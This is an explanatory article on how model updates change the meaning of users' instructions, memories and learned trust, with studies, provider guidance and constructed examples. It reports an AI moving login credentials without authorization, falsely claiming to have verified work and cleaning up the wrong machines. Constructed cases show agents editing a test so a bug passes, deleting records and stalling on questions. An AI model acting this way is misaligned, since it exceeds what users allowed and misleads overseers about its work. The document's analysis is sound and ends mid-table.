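Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, took both roles. Each wrote a set of notes and a graph for every history, and each answered questions from its own memory and from the other's. For a move from writer A to reader B, the measure is:

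retained performance (A → B) = (B's accuracy with A's memory − chance) ÷ (B's accuracy with its own memory − chance)

A value of 1 means B did as well with A's memory as with its own, and a value above 1 means it did better. Dividing by B's score with its own memory avoids blaming the handover when B is simply poor at using memory.

| Format | Reader | Accuracy with own memory | Accuracy with inherited memory | Difference (percentage points) |
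|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.91 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.28 |
| Graph | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.11 |
| Graph | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | +0.02 |

With chance set to zero, these averages give a retained performance of about 0.72 for Qwen reading Llama's notes and 1.26 for Llama reading Qwen's. Performance with the graph barely changed in either direction.

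Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray decided to conclude that notes lose performance in general only if the average loss across both directions exceeded five points. The average loss was −1.47 points, a slight gain, so the study does not support a general loss. The average is small because a large loss in one direction and a large gain in the other cancel out, so someone whose assistant changes in only one direction could still see a large loss.

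The main reason for the difference is that Qwen took better notes. In a calibration run, its notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept 64.5% and took up more space. To find where accuracy was lost, the researchers gave the reader first the correct note and then the original event. About 80% of the shortfall from a perfect score came from writing the notes, and 6% came from finding the right one. The remaining 14% persisted even when the reader had the original event. When Qwen rewrote Llama's notes in its own style, accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

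So the notes failed mostly because facts were missing, and much less because the new reader misunderstood them. This suggests that reinterpretation doesn't explain every failure after an upgrade. But the test was unlikely to reveal reinterpretation, since a random code is either in the notes or not. Two readers can act differently on a note such as "likes folders kept tidy" even if it is complete. Omission is probably a serious problem for private conventions too, because a model that has always archived files has no obvious reason to note that it didn't delete them.

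The graph's stability came from a structure that both models shared. Goyal and Ray built that structure from the same event fields as the test histories, and they caution that other graphs may not transfer as well. The graph also had its own reading method, so the comparison with notes does not test format alone. To store a private convention this way, someone would have to know in advance which fields matter. A graph with a field for "may delete files" would protect the user in the folder example, but only a user who had already noticed the gap would think to add it.

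An update can also make a memory hard to find while leaving its text intact. Search over stored chunks depends on an *embedding model*, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Goyal and Ray replaced one version of such a model with the next. Accuracy rose by 11.90 points over the old index when they converted all the chunks to the new version, but by only 4.96 when they converted half. Lists from the two versions had the same length, so the database accepted the mixture without an error, and a user would notice only that the assistant seemed forgetful.

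### Repairing what the notes left out

Goyal and Ray then tried to repair the inherited memory, aiming for at least 90% of the accuracy the new model reached with its own memory. Working from the notes alone, neither model reached that target for any of the 48 histories, because rewriting can't restore facts missing from the notes. With the raw history available, Qwen succeeded for 34 of the 48, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama succeeded for none, because every attempt hit its output limit before finishing.

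One pair of models can't represent all upgrades, and Goyal and Ray don't claim that it does. Both models are small, and they come from different companies, so neither is an update of the other. The histories were scripted and fit easily into both models' working context. A move between two current versions of ChatGPT or Claude could produce a smaller or larger effect. The value of the raw history depends less on the choice of models, because no model can recover a fact that is missing from its memory.

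People have good reasons to delete old chats, since keeping full histories reduces their privacy. In ChatGPT, OpenAI stores saved memories separately, and deleting a chat does not automatically delete the memories made from it. A user who deletes old chats can therefore still have the memories but lose the only record they could use to correct them.

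## How a new version gives old words a different meaning

The same instruction can produce a different result after an update, because a short request leaves most of its meaning unstated. "Tidy the folder" doesn't specify what to do with duplicates, old drafts or files the user may want back. The model handles these cases, usually without comment, and a new version may handle them differently.

### Where the unstated part comes from

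Providers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is an unreliable assistant and might answer a question with a list of similar questions. In *post-training*, the provider turns it into an assistant by training it on examples of good replies and then rewarding replies that human raters or automated graders prefer.

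Post-training also shapes many things that requests rarely mention, such as how long an answer is, whether it opens with a summary, and whether the model asks before acting. Nobody has to choose each of these individually. If raters tend to prefer answers that open with a summary, the trained model will tend to write them. Yang and colleagues think this is probably why the models they tested were so good at meeting common formatting requirements without instruction. Each version goes through its own post-training, so its defaults can shift even when the provider didn't mean to change them.

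Let A(m) be the set of actions that fit the words of message m. If m is "tidy the folder", A(m) includes both archiving and deleting. Given m in context c, version v of the model takes each possible action a with probability P_v(a | m, c).

- Better instruction following raises the total probability of the actions inside A(m).
- It does not fix how that probability divides among them.

Suppose the old version archived the files 99% of the time and deleted them 1% of the time, while the new one archives them 60% of the time and deletes them 40%. Both versions would get full marks on a test of instruction following, because archiving and deleting both count as tidying. But the user's convention depended entirely on how often the assistant chose each one. If the user instead states the rule, as in "Tidy the folder and delete nothing", deletion is no longer in A(m), the set of acceptable actions,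 and a version that follows instructions better is safer for this user.

### What an update does to unstated requirements

Yang and colleagues compared stated and unstated requirements on three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. They collected candidate requirements from prompts already in use, from GPT-4o's suggestions of how each task could go wrong, and from faults GPT-4o found in smaller models' answers. For each task, they kept 20 requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important.

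Each prompt included ten of the 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Short programs or a language model then graded each answer against every requirement. A person who rechecked 1,095 of these grades agreed with 95.6% of them.

Leaving a requirement unstated lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. In 41.1% of cases, models almost always met the requirement even though it was unstated, but this share varied a great deal with the kind of requirement.

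| Kind of requirement | Cases in which models almost always met it unstated |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Taken from prompts already in use | 65.2% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Found by studying faulty answers | 21.5% |

Developers had mostly written down things the models would have done anyway. The requirements that most needed stating were the ones GPT-4o proposed after examining faulty answers. A user with a private convention is worse off than those developers, because a run of good results gives them no reason to look for faults. The rule in the folder example is also conditional, since it matters only when the folder contains something worth keeping.

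The researchers compared three dated versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most results stayed the same or improved, but 22.9% got worse, including the 5.9% of unstated requirements for which compliance fell by more than 20%. Product descriptions from OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May version, and 14% less likely to mention customer support. Someone pasting the descriptions into a shop's website would have seen no error.

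People rely on many unstated requirements at once, so the chance of a large loss on at least one can be much higher than 5.9%. If a user relies on 20 requirements, each with an independent 5.9% chance of a large loss, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.941^20, or about 70%. Real requirements are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

How often a model met an unstated requirement also varied with what else was in the prompt, and it varied more than twice as much as for stated requirements. Even without an update, adding an unrelated line to an instruction file can therefore disrupt a convention that the file never mentioned.

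Yang and colleagues repeated the work with health advice and lesson plans and found the same pattern at lower rates, with large losses for 4.3% of unstated requirements and 2.3% of stated ones. However, the study used synthetic prompts and no real users, and providers have since replaced the models it tested. The stronger of those models met somewhat more unstated requirements, so current models may do better. The asymmetry still has the same cause, because providers train models to follow what people write and have no way to train for what each user left out.

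### How long a break can stay hidden

The study also gives a formula for how many answers someone must inspect to discover a missing requirement:

N = log(1 − s) ÷ log(1 − r × f × n)

Here, s is the desired chance of discovering the problem, r is the share of requests where the requirement matters, f is the share of those requests where the model fails, and n is the chance that the person notices a failure. If a requirement matters in 20% of requests, the model fails half of those, and the person notices every failure, they need about 29 answers to have a 95% chance of discovering the problem.

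For someone who tidies a folder once a week, that is more than half a year. If they notice only one failure in four, it is 119 weeks. The user in the folder example had stopped checking, so n is close to zero. They would probably discover the problem only when they searched for a file that no longer exists.

### Why stating everything is not a full answer

Users can try to fix this by writing every expectation down, but models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. Yang and colleagues also found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but many of the losses had no such explanation. For instance, GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%.

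A user who reacts to one bad update by writing a long list of rules may weaken the rules that matter most. This effect is probably smaller now. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 follows instructions well enough that one brief instruction can often replace a list of specific ones.

Choosing which requirements to state worked better than stating all of them. The researchers used software to improve Llama 3.3 prompts with 19 requirements. One program rewrote the prompt using a separate score for each requirement, which raised accuracy by 5.8%. Another searched for the best combination of requirements to include, which raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Two general-purpose optimizers that didn't use separate scores improved results on two tasks and slightly worsened them on the third.

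The shorter prompts omit whatever the current version does by default, and the next version may not do it. The researchers therefore advise developers to keep the full list of requirements, test all of them in the background, and choose again which ones to include in the prompt for each new model. Most people who chat with an assistant have never written such a list.

Providers also choose which behaviour to state in instructions and which to leave to the model. Anthropic once gave Claude Code strict rules because older models needed them to avoid "worst case scenarios, such as deleting files". It cut most of that system prompt in July 2026, saying that newer models have better judgement. This leaves more behaviour unstated, and in the experiment unstated behaviour was more likely to get worse after an update. Anthropic can limit the risk by running evaluations before each release, but only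 for the behaviour it thinks to test.

### When better instruction following breaks a prompt

A new model can also break a working prompt by following it more closely. Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, 2026, is the clearest documented case. In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that earlier models had "interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts entirely", whereas Opus 4.7 takes them literally. Anthropic told users to re-tune their prompts and the software they had built around the model.

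Suppose a consultant has a saved prompt for a weekly report in five sections, with the line "Start the first section with a one-sentence summary in bold." The older model applies the line to all five sections. The consultant likes the result, and the clients get used to reading only the bold sentences. After the update, the model writes a bold summary only for the first section.

| Instruction | Older, looser version | Newer, literal version |
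|---|---|---|
| "Start the first section with a summary in bold" | Summary in all five sections | Summary in the first section only |
| "Start every section with a summary in bold" | Summary in all five sections | Summary in all five sections |

The example is invented, but it follows the guidance for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this model does not extend an instruction from one item to another on its own, particularly at lower effort, and recommends wording such as "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one". The second row of the table supports this advice, because the fuller wording would have worked with both models, though the consultant had no reason to use it with the older one.

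In the notation above, the older version sometimes acted outside A(m), and the user came to depend on this. Instructions that older models ignored can cause the reverse problem. An instruction file might contain the line "keep answers under 100 words", which the user added for a reason they have forgotten and which older models ignored on long questions. A new model that obeys the line will start cutting those answers short.

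Every's *Vibe Check* (2026), a technology publication's review released the day after Opus 4.7, found that the model gave the best results its testers had seen on their coding benchmark when they wrote a detailed brief, but hedged or stalled when they left details out. Stalling is inconvenient, but it shows the user that something is missing. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), however, describes the model as better at handling ambiguity than Opus 4.6. The review rests on a day of testing and the guide comes from the model's seller, so neither is conclusive.

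The same release changed other defaults. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect shorter answers to simple questions, fewer calls to tools such as search, and less delegation to subagents, which are extra copies of a model that work on parts of a task. A week later, while explaining the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as "quite verbose" compared with its predecessor. Both descriptions can be true if the model writes less on easy tasks and more on hard ones. Users could not have predicted from either description how the model would handle a particular request.

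Willison (2026) notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Opus 4.7 arrived in the Claude app with a revised system prompt. People who used it there had to deal with both changes at once.

The move towards literal reading began earlier and involves more than one company. In its guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic warned customers that they might have to ask explicitly for the "above and beyond" behaviour of older models. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as literal and thorough, with a more concise default style, and advises developers of conversational products to specify warmth and personality if they want them.

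A new version can take polite requests more literally. Anthropic warns that if someone writes "can you suggest some changes", its latest models will sometimes only suggest them, even if the person wanted the changes made. "Can you" was one of the habitual phrases in the chat logs that Zhu and colleagues studied, and many people use it to give an order.

The trend has not been steady either. Opus 4.8 does not infer requests that the user didn't make. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes fixes nearby code or extends behaviour that the task never mentioned when it is given an open-ended feature to build. A programmer used to Opus 4.8 leaving unmentioned code alone would have to start asking for that explicitly. Anthropic suggests an instruction that substantially reduces these unrequested changes, with no measurable loss in task success.

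Literal reading of instructions helps people who write their rules down, and it should make their prompts more dependable over several updates. It doesn't help with a request like "tidy the folder", because the literal meaning of "tidy" doesn't specify whether to remove old files.

### A phrase that stopped working

Explicit wording can also lose its effect, as it did with Claude Fable 5.2. Reasoning privately before a reply improves Claude's answers to hard questions but takes time and costs money. In April 2026, Anthropic suggested that people who wanted Opus 4.7 to reason less add a line ending "When in doubt, respond directly." Such lines, including the earlier example "answer directly without deliberating," don't stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort and above. Anthropic now tells developers to delete them and lower the effort setting.

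For most people the result is a slower and more expensive answer, but some developers get no answer at all. The private reasoning counts towards the limit a developer sets on the length of a response, so a limit chosen for short, direct answers can run out before the model writes any visible text. The response includes a code showing that it hit the limit, but the code doesn't identify the sentence in the prompt that had previously kept the model within it.

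The replacement control, effort levels, has a similar weakness. Anthropic warns that the same level does not mean the same amount of thinking in every model. At low effort, Fable 5.1 is less likely than Fable 5 to search for information and more likely to answer from memory. Someone who always uses low effort for quick factual questions will get answers that look the same but may be out of date.

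### The 2023 argument over GPT-4

In 2023, researchers were already arguing about how to describe such changes. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the paper's first edition, accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

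The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the tests did not show that. Every number in the first test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the scores reflected a change in the model's default answer when it could not work out whether a number was prime. In the programming test, the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the answer from running unedited. The test did not check whether the code inside the marks was correct.

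Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime and still found that accuracy dropped, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June version responding less to a request to reason step by step. Something similar happened with Fable 5.2, except that the phrase there was supposed to reduce the reasoning.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right to separate capability from behaviour, as the formatting marks show. The model may have been able to program as well as before, but the marks broke software that ran its answers directly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that this distinction is little comfort to a user whose prompts stop working. If the ability remains, new wording can usually recover the old result, but the user first has to know that new wording is needed.

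### Whose fault a broken convention is

One could argue that the user is entirely to blame, because the prompt was always incomplete and the old version happened to fill the gap in a way the user liked. The consultant, for example, asked for one bold summary, and the new version provides one. Providers have long told people to be explicit, and Anthropic advises them to think of Claude as a capable new employee who doesn't know their norms. A provider could hardly improve a model if it had to preserve every default, since some users depend even on its mistakes. Software engineers know this as Hyrum's law, which holds that with enough users, somebody will rely on every observable behaviour of a system.

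But the user often had no practical way to write a complete prompt. Unstated requirements are hard to discover, and the experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that stating all of them can make results worse. Much of what providers sell is also the ability to get good results from short requests. And some users were following the provider's own advice when they copied a recommended line about responding directly, which later stopped working.

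The second argument is stronger where the old behaviour was consistent, the request was ordinary, and the provider had encouraged people to rely on that behaviour. It is weak where the user relied on the model to ignore the plain words of the prompt. By that standard, the consultant has little to complain about. The user whose folder lost its files has a much stronger complaint, because archiving was a reasonable reading of the request and nothing suggested that the model's behaviour might change.

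People tend to keep the default they receive, even when the provider tells them it has changed. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code in March 2026, it explained the change inside the product and later added startup notices and a visible effort selector. Most users stayed on the lower setting, even as users complained about the model's intelligence. Some may have preferred the lower setting, but Anthropic restored the higher default a month later.

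Developers also have more time than users to prepare for a new model. Anthropic began adjusting Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the release, because each of its models behaves slightly differently. Users had to start adjusting on release day, without knowing which of their habits to check first.

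## When the changed meaning concerns permission, limits or warnings

Users rely on some private conventions to control what an assistant does and how they check its work. A programmer might type "can you deploy this?" to find out whether a change is ready, or take the word "done" to mean that the tests have passed. If a new model version interprets or uses those words differently, the user loses that control, often without noticing. The harm depends on whether the words gave permission, set a limit, reported on finished work or called for extra care.

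### Permission: "can you deploy this?"

In a constructed example, a programmer runs an online shop with the help of a coding agent. Before putting a change live for customers, the programmer always asks the agent, "can you deploy this?" The old version treats this as a question. It runs the tests, lists anything unfinished and answers yes or no, and the programmer then types "go ahead". The updated version treats the same words as an order and deploys the change. The programmer will hear within minutes if the checkout page breaks, but if the change charges the wrong sales tax, nobody may notice until someone does the accounts.

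Both readings are normal English. In his 1975 essay *Indirect Speech Acts*, the philosopher John Searle explained how "Can you pass the salt?" works as a request even though it literally asks about an ability. The listener assumes the speaker has a reason for asking, but the answer is obviously yes, so the speaker must want something else. Since it only makes sense to ask people for things they are able to do, a question about ability suggests a request. In Searle's account, the speaker asks the question and, by asking it, also makes the request.

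That inference depends on the answer being obvious. Nobody at dinner doubts that a neighbour can pass the salt, but the programmer may not know whether the tests pass or whether the agent has access to the live site. A colleague used to how this programmer talks would know whether the words were a question or a request. A new model version has only its defaults and any record of earlier exchanges it receives.

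GPT-6 Astra leans towards asking. For developers who find this too cautious, OpenAI supplies text instructing the model to treat "can you...", "I want to..." and "help me..." as "instructions to do the work and take action". Under these instructions, the model must not stop after answering "Yes" or proposing a plan, but the programmer in the example wanted only that "yes".

Another of OpenAI's sample texts instructs the model to do all the preparation first, so that the user's approval is the final step, and gives deploying a change as an example. But under the same text, the model needn't ask permission for anything "strongly implied from the task instruction". "Can you deploy this?" implies permission to deploy only if it is an order rather than a question. A developer who uses both texts has probably made the model more likely to read it as an order, and a user of the finished product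 would not see either text.

Anthropic offers developers two opposite instructions for Claude. One has it make changes by default and infer the most likely meaning of an unclear request. The other has it give only information and recommendations until the user clearly asks for a change. The same question to the same model version can therefore lead to changes in one product and only advice in another. OpenAI puts GPT-5.6's policy on confirming high-risk actions in the system message, partly so that it can update the policy quickly. After such an update, a phrase can lose its protective meaning even though the model is the same.

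Someone whose old agent waited for an answer may have learned to leave its question open as a way of saying "not yet". *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, describes a different arrangement for Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. Silence therefore still works as "not yet", but only when the model judges the decision to be consequential.

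### Limits: "only look at the tests"

A limit can be explicit and still have several meanings. "Only look at the tests" allows at least three.

| Reading | What the agent may read | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the tests and report | Test files | Nothing |
| Work only on the tests | Anything | Test files |
| Deal with the tests first | Anything | Anything, once the tests are dealt with |

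Suppose the old version always took the first reading and the new one takes the second. The new version finds a test that fails because the shop's program miscalculates refunds, and it edits the test to expect the wrong amount. All the tests now pass, and the agent reports, truthfully, that it changed only test files. The program still miscalculates refunds, but the test no longer detects the fault. Unless the programmer reads the list of changes, they won't find out until a customer disputes a refund, perhaps months later.

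A request can also have limits that the user doesn't state. OpenAI describes a user who asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running. The job could not read its cloud files, so Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials, copied credentials to another machine and restarted the job. The user had not authorized moving credentials and had presumably never thought to forbid it.

Better memory for limits can also cause problems. According to OpenAI, earlier models sometimes treated a message sent in the middle of a task as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints, whereas Astra takes in the message and keeps to the broader task. This is an improvement for most people, but a user of the older models may have learned to lift a limit simply by moving on to another request. With Astra, "only look at the tests" might still apply when the user later asks it to fix the program,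 so Astra might suggest a fix without making it.

Anthropic suggests an instruction for Claude Fable 5 that would support the first reading, "Report your findings and stop." Anthropic wrote it for when users are describing a problem, asking a question or thinking aloud. "Only look at the tests" is phrased as an order, so the model might not apply the instruction to it.

### Reports: "done" as a sign that checks passed

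Here the user interprets the model's words. Suppose a researcher has an agent update the figures in a weekly report. The old version compares the totals with the source data before it writes "done", and the researcher relies on this. The new version writes "done" as soon as it has entered the figures. One week a total is wrong, and the researcher sends the report to a funder and learns of the error only when the funder spots it. The agent does nothing without permission, and it is the researcher who takes the harmful step of sending the report.

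Neither version's report was false, since "done" can mean either thing, so training models to be honest solves only part of the problem. That training has made progress. When OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write new replies to past ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty 10% less often. False reports still occur in coding work. In one case at OpenAI, Sol edited a research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. This came out only when someone challenged it.

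A model can also report less than before. Anthropic warns that its latest models may skip the summary after using tools, and its guide to Fable 5.1 describes final messages that cover only the last step of a task. A user accustomed to full recaps may assume that "done" refers to the whole task.

Developers can also change what "done" means. OpenAI describes Astra as thorough in testing its code, sometimes more than a small task needs, and offers text that tells it not to write tests for certain small, reversible changes. Adding this text may be reasonable, but users who read "done" won't know that it now covers less testing.

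The best remedy is to tie claims to evidence. For long tasks, Anthropic recommends that developers tell Fable 5 to check every progress claim against the result of an actual step. In its tests, this nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Its stricter text for agents that handle payments lets Claude say that it made a check only if a result from the current session showed this before it acted, and requires Claude to say plainly if it skipped a required check. Users who get such reports no longer have to guess what one word means.

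### Warning phrases for distress or doubt

Some people develop phrases that call for a different kind of response. In a hypothetical case, a person with panic attacks uses an assistant for office work. Over several months, they find that when they write "grey day", the old version drops the task, writes in short sentences and suggests ringing a friend they once mentioned. The new version takes "grey day" as a remark about the weather, replies kindly and returns to the spreadsheet. Nothing visibly goes wrong, and distress makes it hard to notice that a familiar response is missing, so the person may realise only after the attack has passed, or never.

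Expressions of doubt can also change meaning. A user may have learned that "are you sure?" made the old version rework its answer and name the weakest point. If the new version treats the question as a request for reassurance, it may just repeat the answer more firmly. The user then takes the firmer wording as a sign that the assistant checked the answer again, and learns otherwise when the answer turns out to be wrong.

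Tests of how models respond to distress don't cover private phrases like "grey day". In its simulated ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that mental-health responses that broke its rules fell from 0.03% with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good news for people whose distress is clear from what they write. But only the person who uses "grey day" knows what it means, so a reply that ignores it doesn't break the rules.

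Protective behaviour may also depend on one product's system prompt. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the restricted-access counterpart of Fable 5.1, the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt made such responses less common. Another developer's app would have no such instructions unless its developer wrote them.

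Anthropic's advice on medicines suggests that such wording has to fit the model closely. Anthropic gives developers a block of text about children's doses to copy exactly, and the wording differs between models. One version adds that if a person mentions emotional distress and asks about a dose or limit, Claude should withhold the figure and respond to the distress. If the provider adjusts its own protective text for different models, users probably can't assume that a private phrase will carry over without testing it.

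A developer's efforts to cut needless caution could also stop a private convention from producing a warning. OpenAI's sample texts for Astra include the line "Do not introduce unsolicited warnings, disclaimers, approval flows". A warning that a user requested in writing is not unsolicited, but if the user only learned that a phrase usually produced one, the model has little basis for treating the phrase as a request.

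### Instructions that offset an old version

A *compensating instruction* is a line written to offset a tendency of one model version. Several of the stored instructions described earlier were of this kind and could overcorrect once the tendency was gone.

The following example is constructed, and so are its numbers. An agent looks after the patient records of a small clinic. Suppose that each version *v* has a caution threshold *t*, and that it asks before any action whose risk is above that threshold. A line in the instruction file shifts the threshold by an amount *d*, so that the agent asks when

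risk > *t* + *d*

Four of its jobs carry these risks: correcting a misspelt name (1), sending appointment reminders (2), merging duplicate records (5) and deleting records that look out of date (8).

| Version and instruction | *t* + *d* | Correct a name | Send reminders | Merge duplicates | Delete old records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no line | 1 | acts | asks | asks | asks |
| A, "do not ask, just act" | 1 + 5 = 6 | acts | acts | acts | asks |
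| B, same line | 6 + 5 = 11 | acts | acts | acts | acts |
| B, "check with me first" | 6 − 3 = 3 | acts | acts | asks | asks |
| C, same line | 4 − 3 = 1 | acts | asks | asks | asks |

Version A asks about nearly everything, so the clinic's manager adds the instruction "do not ask, just act". The agent now asks only before deleting records, which is what the manager wanted. The instruction appears to forbid all questions, but in practice it means "ask only about serious things".

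The first update brings version B, which is bolder. Its threshold is already 6, so it would have behaved as the manager wished without any added line. The old line raises the threshold to 11, and the agent deletes the records of patients who come once a year. The manager finds out when one of them rings for an appointment. They restore what they can from a backup and replace the line with "check with me first". This works well with version B. Reminders go out overnight, and the agent asks before it merges or deletes anything.

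The second update causes the opposite failure. Version C is more cautious than B, and with the new line it asks before sending reminders as well. The overnight job stops at "Shall I send these?" until someone arrives in the morning. If nobody sees the question in time, patients miss their appointments. Without the line, version C would have sent the reminders and still asked about merging and deleting.

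The manager tuned *t* + *d* by watching what the agent did, but the file records only *d*. An update changes *t*, and the file doesn't show what value of *t* the line was meant for. The sum is a simplification, because real models have no single setting for caution and a sentence does not shift their caution by a fixed amount.

OpenAI's recent releases followed a similar pattern. For GPT-5.5, the company told developers to be explicit about when a coding agent should continue and when it should ask for help. GPT-5.6 Sol then proved more persistent and went beyond users' intentions more often. Its successor, Astra, asks more often than Sol and earlier models did. A team that added restraints because of Sol could find that Astra stops too often. If it then adds OpenAI's text about a "bias towards action", it will have a new instruction to remember at the next release. OpenAI's suggested texts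 address behaviour it observed in Astra, but the company presents them as a starting point for the whole GPT-6 family and tells developers to evaluate them with the model they choose.

Some evidence suggests that added instructions and a model's own tendencies reinforce each other. OpenAI observed that Sol could overreach more when the system prompt emphasized persistence. Opus 4.6 is one of the models that overuse tools when an old instruction stresses tool use. Anthropic says it might also delete files, overwrite shared code or post to outside services if it has no guidance. An old "just act" instruction would be risky with that model, though Anthropic does not report an accident from this combination.

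Anthropic's text for making Fable 5.1 more independent has a comparable side effect. Anthropic warns that it can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. Much of the text's effect comes from its opening, which tells the model that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions. If a user runs the agent overnight and later works alongside it with the same file, the assistant will still act as if the user is away.

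The providers' texts are safer than the manager's line, "Do not ask, just act", in that they include exceptions. OpenAI's excludes actions that are "clearly destructive or irreversible", and Anthropic's requires the model to stop for destructive actions and real changes of scope. The manager's line was safe only because version A did not fully follow it.

### Documented differences between versions

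The providers' documents describe several changes in how readily a model acts without being asked or stays within limits.

| Change of model | Reported difference | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | More actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, though still rare | Both models continued the same staff coding conversations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | More questions where earlier models assumed, and fewer crossed limits | OpenAI's guide and tests |
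| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | May ask permission for work already requested, or add fixes nobody requested | Anthropic's guide, no rates |
| Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | Slightly worse in tests of aligned behaviour | Anthropic's alignment assessment |

The first comparison comes closest to an experiment. OpenAI could not let the two models alter real systems, so another model imitated the tools, using a copy of the code and a record of earlier results. A monitor then graded each model's final turn. To test how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI had a judge model pick the real conversation out of pairs. The judge chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. OpenAI also saw an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol in use by its staff.

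The last row shows that a newer model isn't always better behaved. Anthropic rates Mythos 5's behavior as roughly equal to Opus 4.8's and better than that of all other earlier Claude models except Mythos Preview. It also notes that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

None of these tests measures whether an update breaks a private convention, and the providers' documents describe no controlled study that does. Researchers would need to find out what a phrase had come to mean to a particular user under the old version, then give the same phrase to the new one. OpenAI's replay holds the conversation fixed, but its monitor judges what a reasonable user would object to. A programmer who uses "can you deploy this?" as a real question might object if the assistant deployed the code, even though most reasonable users would want it to.

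Individual accidents are weaker evidence about updates. Monitoring found the cases in which Sol moved credentials, falsely claimed to have verified something and cleaned up the wrong virtual machines. OpenAI does not report what GPT-5.5 would have done in the same situations, so these cases can't show that the change of version caused them. The lost family photos and deleted home directories described earlier can't show this either, because nothing in the records indicates that a model had begun to read a familiar phrase differently.

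Users may have trouble making the comparison themselves, because one name can cover several versions. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna under the existing names, but kept the July versions in Codex and in ChatGPT's Work mode. Someone who learned how Sol responds to "can you" in ordinary chat could get a different version of Sol in Codex on the same day.

### Why a better average does not protect a convention

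There is good evidence that the newest models respect limits better overall. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests. Except where the table notes them, OpenAI left out the extra safeguards it normally adds.

| Test (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorized target in a difficult or impossible task | 48% | 0% |
| Failed in computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour | 22.0% | 2.4% |
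| The same tasks, with automatic review of actions | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Tried to get around a restriction | 0.29% | 0.00% |

Anthropic's models improved on the same computer-use tasks, from 18.3% for Fable 5 to 9.5% for Fable 5.1. These are large gains, and if we know nothing about a user's habits, we should expect the newer model to be safer for them.

The study of benchmark scores described earlier found that a better average can still hide new failures. If the computer-use test had 1,000 tasks, Sol would fail about 220 and Astra about 24. The two rates would be the same whether those 24 were all tasks that Sol also failed or all tasks that Sol handled safely. If a user's one important phrase is among the new failures, the update has made things worse for that user, even though it removed about 200 failures elsewhere.

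The tests also leave out limits that only the user knows about. If a programmer has come to use "only look at the tests" to mean "change nothing", a model could score perfectly and still edit that programmer's files.

No default would suit every user, either. One programmer says "can you deploy this?" as a question and another says it as an order, and both may have learned from the old version that they would be understood. A provider who has to choose can reasonably have the assistant ask before acting, because an unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unwanted deployment. But this holds only while someone is there to answer, and nobody was available to answer questions about the clinic's overnight reminders.

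## How an update makes learned trust unreliable

People who use an assistant every day rarely check all of its work, since that would use up much of the time it saves. They learn where it goes wrong and check there. For example, a bookkeeper who finds that an assistant adds up invoices correctly but misreads handwritten dates may check only the dates. An *error boundary* is the line a user has learned to draw between the cases a model gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

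Users learn an error boundary, like a private convention, from experience with one model version, and most never write it down. But an update can make that knowledge unreliable without changing how the model interprets any phrase. A new version may understand the bookkeeper's request exactly as before and read every date correctly, but start making mistakes in the totals.

### How a more accurate version can let more errors through

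Suppose an old version gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right. The user knows which 200 it gets wrong, checks only those and corrects them. The new version gets 900 right, but it fails on 80 of the tasks the old version got right.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
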